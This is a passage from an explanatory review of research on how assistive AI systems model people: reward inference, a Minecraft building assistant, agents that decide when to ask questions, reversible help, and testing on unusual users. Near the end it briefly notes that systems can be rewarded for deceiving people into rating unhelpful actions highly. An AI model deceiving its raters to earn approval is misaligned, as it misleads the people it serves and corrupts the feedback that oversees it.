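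Suppose, for example, that a place carries a bonus of 950 on arrival and a charge of 1,000 on leaving one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.95, the later charge is equivalent to a charge of 950 on arrival. The two cancel, so a system can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward includes them. A system that assumes a factor of 0.96 values the charge at 960, so if it includes both in her reward, it counts every visit as a loss of 10.

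Hong and colleagues are optimistic and Skalse and Abate are pessimistic largely because they make different assumptions about what a reward can be. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, and their landing game leaves no room for huge bonuses that cancel out. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward. They also object to measuring the distance between the numbers that describe two rewards, because two tiny rewards can be close together and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Designers can gain some protection by considering only simple rewards, provided the person's true reward is among them. The pessimistic results show which errors can't be ruled out, but those errors may be rare in practice.

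*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more recent positive result. It explicitly assumes that a person acts as if they had a slightly different reward, and that this reward is the same in every environment. With enough data, a system that learns this reward does about as well in new environments as the person would. The assumption covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the task or noisier than expected, but probably not someone who is overconfident in one place and cautious in another.

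### What a correct model gains

A system with a wrong model of people misses information that a correct model would have extracted from their behaviour. Chan and colleagues found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than perfect planning does. They measured this with simulated drivers, each of whom had one of four equally likely rewards. Identifying a driver's reward takes 1.39 nats of information. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 nats, about half of that, while those who planned seven steps ahead revealed only 0.004.

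Random errors can help in a similar way, because how often someone picks the worse of two options shows how much they prefer the better one. If they always picked the better one, their choices would show only which one they prefer.

All of this requires the observer to have the right model. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, which would bring their behavior closer to the model. They did not test this on people.

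### A building assistant tested with people

The theory does not determine how much a wrong model hurts performance in practice. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared several models of people by training an assistant with each. The assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. Each correct block adds one point to a shared score and each wrong one subtracts a point, so the assistant should place a block once it is about 50% confident that the block is correct, compared with 75% for acting in the shop.

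The assistant resembles a theory-of-mind network attached to a planner. One output of its network predicts which type of block belongs in each position, and another predicts the player's next action. A search program uses both to compare possible moves. When Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning method that did not separate prediction from planning, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points.

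The researchers compared eight simulated builders. Two had learned to build by trial and error, without human data. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had played 18 games in total, half alone and half with an experienced player's help. The other three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both builders trained without human data and the best builder of each of the other two kinds, with probabilities calculated from the published losses.

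| Simulated builder | Probability typically given to a person's action | House finished after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily optimal, no human data | 0.0005% | 96% | 100% |
| Planner, no human data | 0.1% | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning | 14% | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The builders trained without human data were far too fast and predicted people very badly. The imitators predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Adding planning to the imitators brought their speed close to that of real people and hardly worsened their predictions.

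Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each builder and tested it with all eight. Assistants trained with the two builders that used no human data did worst, and those trained with the builders that combined imitation and planning did best. This suggests that a simulator needs some human data, though data from five people may be enough. But six of the eight builders were based on the same recordings, which may have favoured assistants trained with those six.

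In the final study, sixteen people each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with the new assistant than alone. Several were impressed that when they removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant removed others like them.

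The study shows that an assistant trained with simulated builders can help real ones. It does not show how much a worse model of people would have hurt the assistant's performance, because, of the assistants trained with simulated builders, the researchers tested only the one trained with their preferred builder on real people. Testing one trained with the noisily optimal builder as well would have allowed a direct comparison. The imitating assistant was trained by a different method altogether, so its low rating can't be attributed to a wrong model of people.

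Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train language assistants the same way, with a language model playing the human. These assistants would inherit the faults of user simulators, such as being too polite and patient.

### Noticing that a person is unfamiliar

A system could hold back whenever someone behaves unlike the people in its training population. Suppose a check in the shop correctly flags half of the unusual customers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and the system holds back for everyone flagged. The average gain rises only from 0.56 to 0.62, but the average loss among unusual customers falls from 2 to 1.

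The usual tests of a network's confidence can't replace such a check. In the standard procedure, which Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) describe in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, researchers draw settings for the simulator, generate data, let the network infer the settings and check, for example, that its 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. All the data come from the simulator, so the test doesn't check the network on people whose behaviour the simulator can't produce. The observer that reported 96% instead of 25% would pass on the near-deterministic agents it was trained on. A network that ignores behaviour and always reports the population's averages can also pass, so Bürkner and colleagues recommend also checking how narrow the ranges are.

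Looking for people whom the model fits badly can miss errors in the model. Skalse and Abate note that if a person takes every action with some probability, there is always a reward for which noisy rationality predicts exactly that behaviour. A value learner that may infer any reward will therefore find one that fits the diner, and the check won't flag her. A learner limited to a few goals can detect that none of them fits her, but it can't infer any goal its designers left out.

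A model can also fit a person's decisions badly because the data are incomplete. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a doctor's decision may look wrong because the record omits something the doctor saw. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. If that change is small and plausible, the record may be incomplete, and a system that corrected for the doctor's supposed bias would make matters worse.

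### Asking before acting

A system that is unsure what a user wants can ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant called REVOIR that decides when to do so. A language model lists several goals the user might have and rates how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then predicts how a user with each goal would answer a question, and what it would do next. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than the expected result of acting at once.

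On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an assistant trained specifically to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct a wrong answer to a question, REVOIR often determined that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models were less adaptable, and they asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

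Language models simulated the users in these tests. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, so the tests included some mismatch, though probably much less than REVOIR would face with real people.

A wrong model of people also distorts a system's decision about whether to ask a question. Suppose a customer always answers truthfully, so that help after a question is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking. The overconfident shop assistant estimates that acting at once is worth 0.85, so it asks only if the penalty is less than 0.15. Asking would actually improve the result by 3 minus the penalty. Asking helps most when the system's estimates reflect its uncertainty, but an overconfident system's estimates don't. Designers could reduce this risk by having the system ask a fixed share of the time, or always before expensive actions.

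In *PACT* (2026), He, Li and colleagues tested a household robot that decides whether to ask a person about their intentions before helping. The robot worked with ten simulated people over several days. Versions that asked generally identified intentions more reliably than versions that didn't, especially when the person or the home changed between days. This suggests a robot should ask more when it meets someone new.

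He and colleagues score the robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. This score ignores the harm done by wrong help. Suppose a robot is right 60% of the time without asking, and 80% of the time if it asks at every second step. Its score falls from 0.60 to 0.53 when it asks. But if right help is worth 1 point and wrong help loses 3, the average value of its help rises from −0.6 to 0.2, before subtracting anything for the questions.

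### Limiting help that people cannot undo

Designers can also reduce the harm each mistake does. If a customer can return the wrong product immediately, her loss might be 0.5 instead of 3. The threshold for acting then falls from 75% to 33%. The assistant that reports 96% when the true probability is 25% still acts too often, but the average loss falls from 2 to 0.125. Unlike a check for unusual people, this protection works even if the system doesn't detect that its model is wrong.

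Most of the assistants that worked with people had this protection. Minecraft players could remove wrong blocks, and the virtual-reality pointing system withheld doubtful suggestions. These studies show that systems can be helpful within such limits, but none compared reversible with irreversible help.

Designers have to know which of a robot's mistakes people can undo. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) simulates how people react when a household robot acts on its own. A misplaced remote control is a minor nuisance, but raw steak left out of the fridge may spoil before anyone notices. A robot could therefore move the remote control based on a guess about what someone wants, but ask before moving the steak.

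### Testing on people missing from the data

None of these safeguards reveals who is missing from the training data. *HABIT* (2026), a data set for training robots to work beside people, shows how testing can reveal this. Robots trained on it coped well with changes in people's clothing and body shape. The researchers then added a second person, though every recording contained only one. The robots still completed 65% of their tasks and avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which could never happen in the recordings.

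The average success rate did not reveal this problem, and an ordinary sample of users would not either if the affected group is small. Suppose an assistant fails for 30% of people with a tremor. A test that includes two such people has a 49% chance of finding no failures among them, but with twenty the chance drops below 0.1%. Researchers therefore need to recruit such groups deliberately. In the Minecraft study, only one of the five recorded builders had never played the game, so beginners would be an obvious group to test.

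Some tests may not need many people. *InteractiveWorld* (2026) evaluates assistants that guide someone through tasks in a simulated world. Replacing one simulated person with another changed an assistant's result by at most three tasks out of 36. For one assistant, simulated and real people agreed about as closely as three real participants agreed with one another. Simulated people may be good enough for measuring an assistant's average success on tasks like these, but three participants are too few to show how the assistant would do with unusual people.

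### Feedback after deployment

A system that keeps learning from its users probably doesn't need all these safeguards where people correct its mistakes promptly and clearly, as the Minecraft players did. If the assistant fetches the wrong product, for example, the customer sends it back and the assistant learns. The safeguards are also less necessary for frequency mismatches, which further observation eventually corrects.

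A system needs a model of people to interpret their feedback. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot learns from a person's action depends on what it thinks the person would have done if they had wanted something else. The same applies when the person does nothing. The simulated people in *Robots That Take Initiative* sometimes go along with the robot's mistakes because undoing them would waste effort.

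Suppose a robot is 50% sure that someone likes her laptop on the sofa, and assumes that people correct 90% of mistakes and never correct anything else. If it puts the laptop there and she leaves it, its confidence rises to 91%, and after three such occasions to 99.9%. If people correct only 30% of mistakes, the right figure after three occasions is 74%, just below the shop assistant's threshold. If this person never corrects small mistakes, her leaving the laptop there is no evidence that she likes it there, and the right figure is still 50%.

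Explicit approval can mislead too. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people can be fooled into rating unhelpful actions highly, which rewards a system for deceiving them. Their method avoids this by scoring the assistant on the true goal instead of approval. This is possible in training because the simulator stores the house plan, but after deployment only the user knows the goal.

Designers can check how the robot interprets silence by asking a random sample of users who didn't correct it whether the help was what they wanted. If a quarter say no, the robot's 99.9% estimate is clearly wrong, and the designers can lower the correction rate it assumes. People's answers may also be inaccurate, but the survey doesn't depend on the robot's assumption about how often people correct it.
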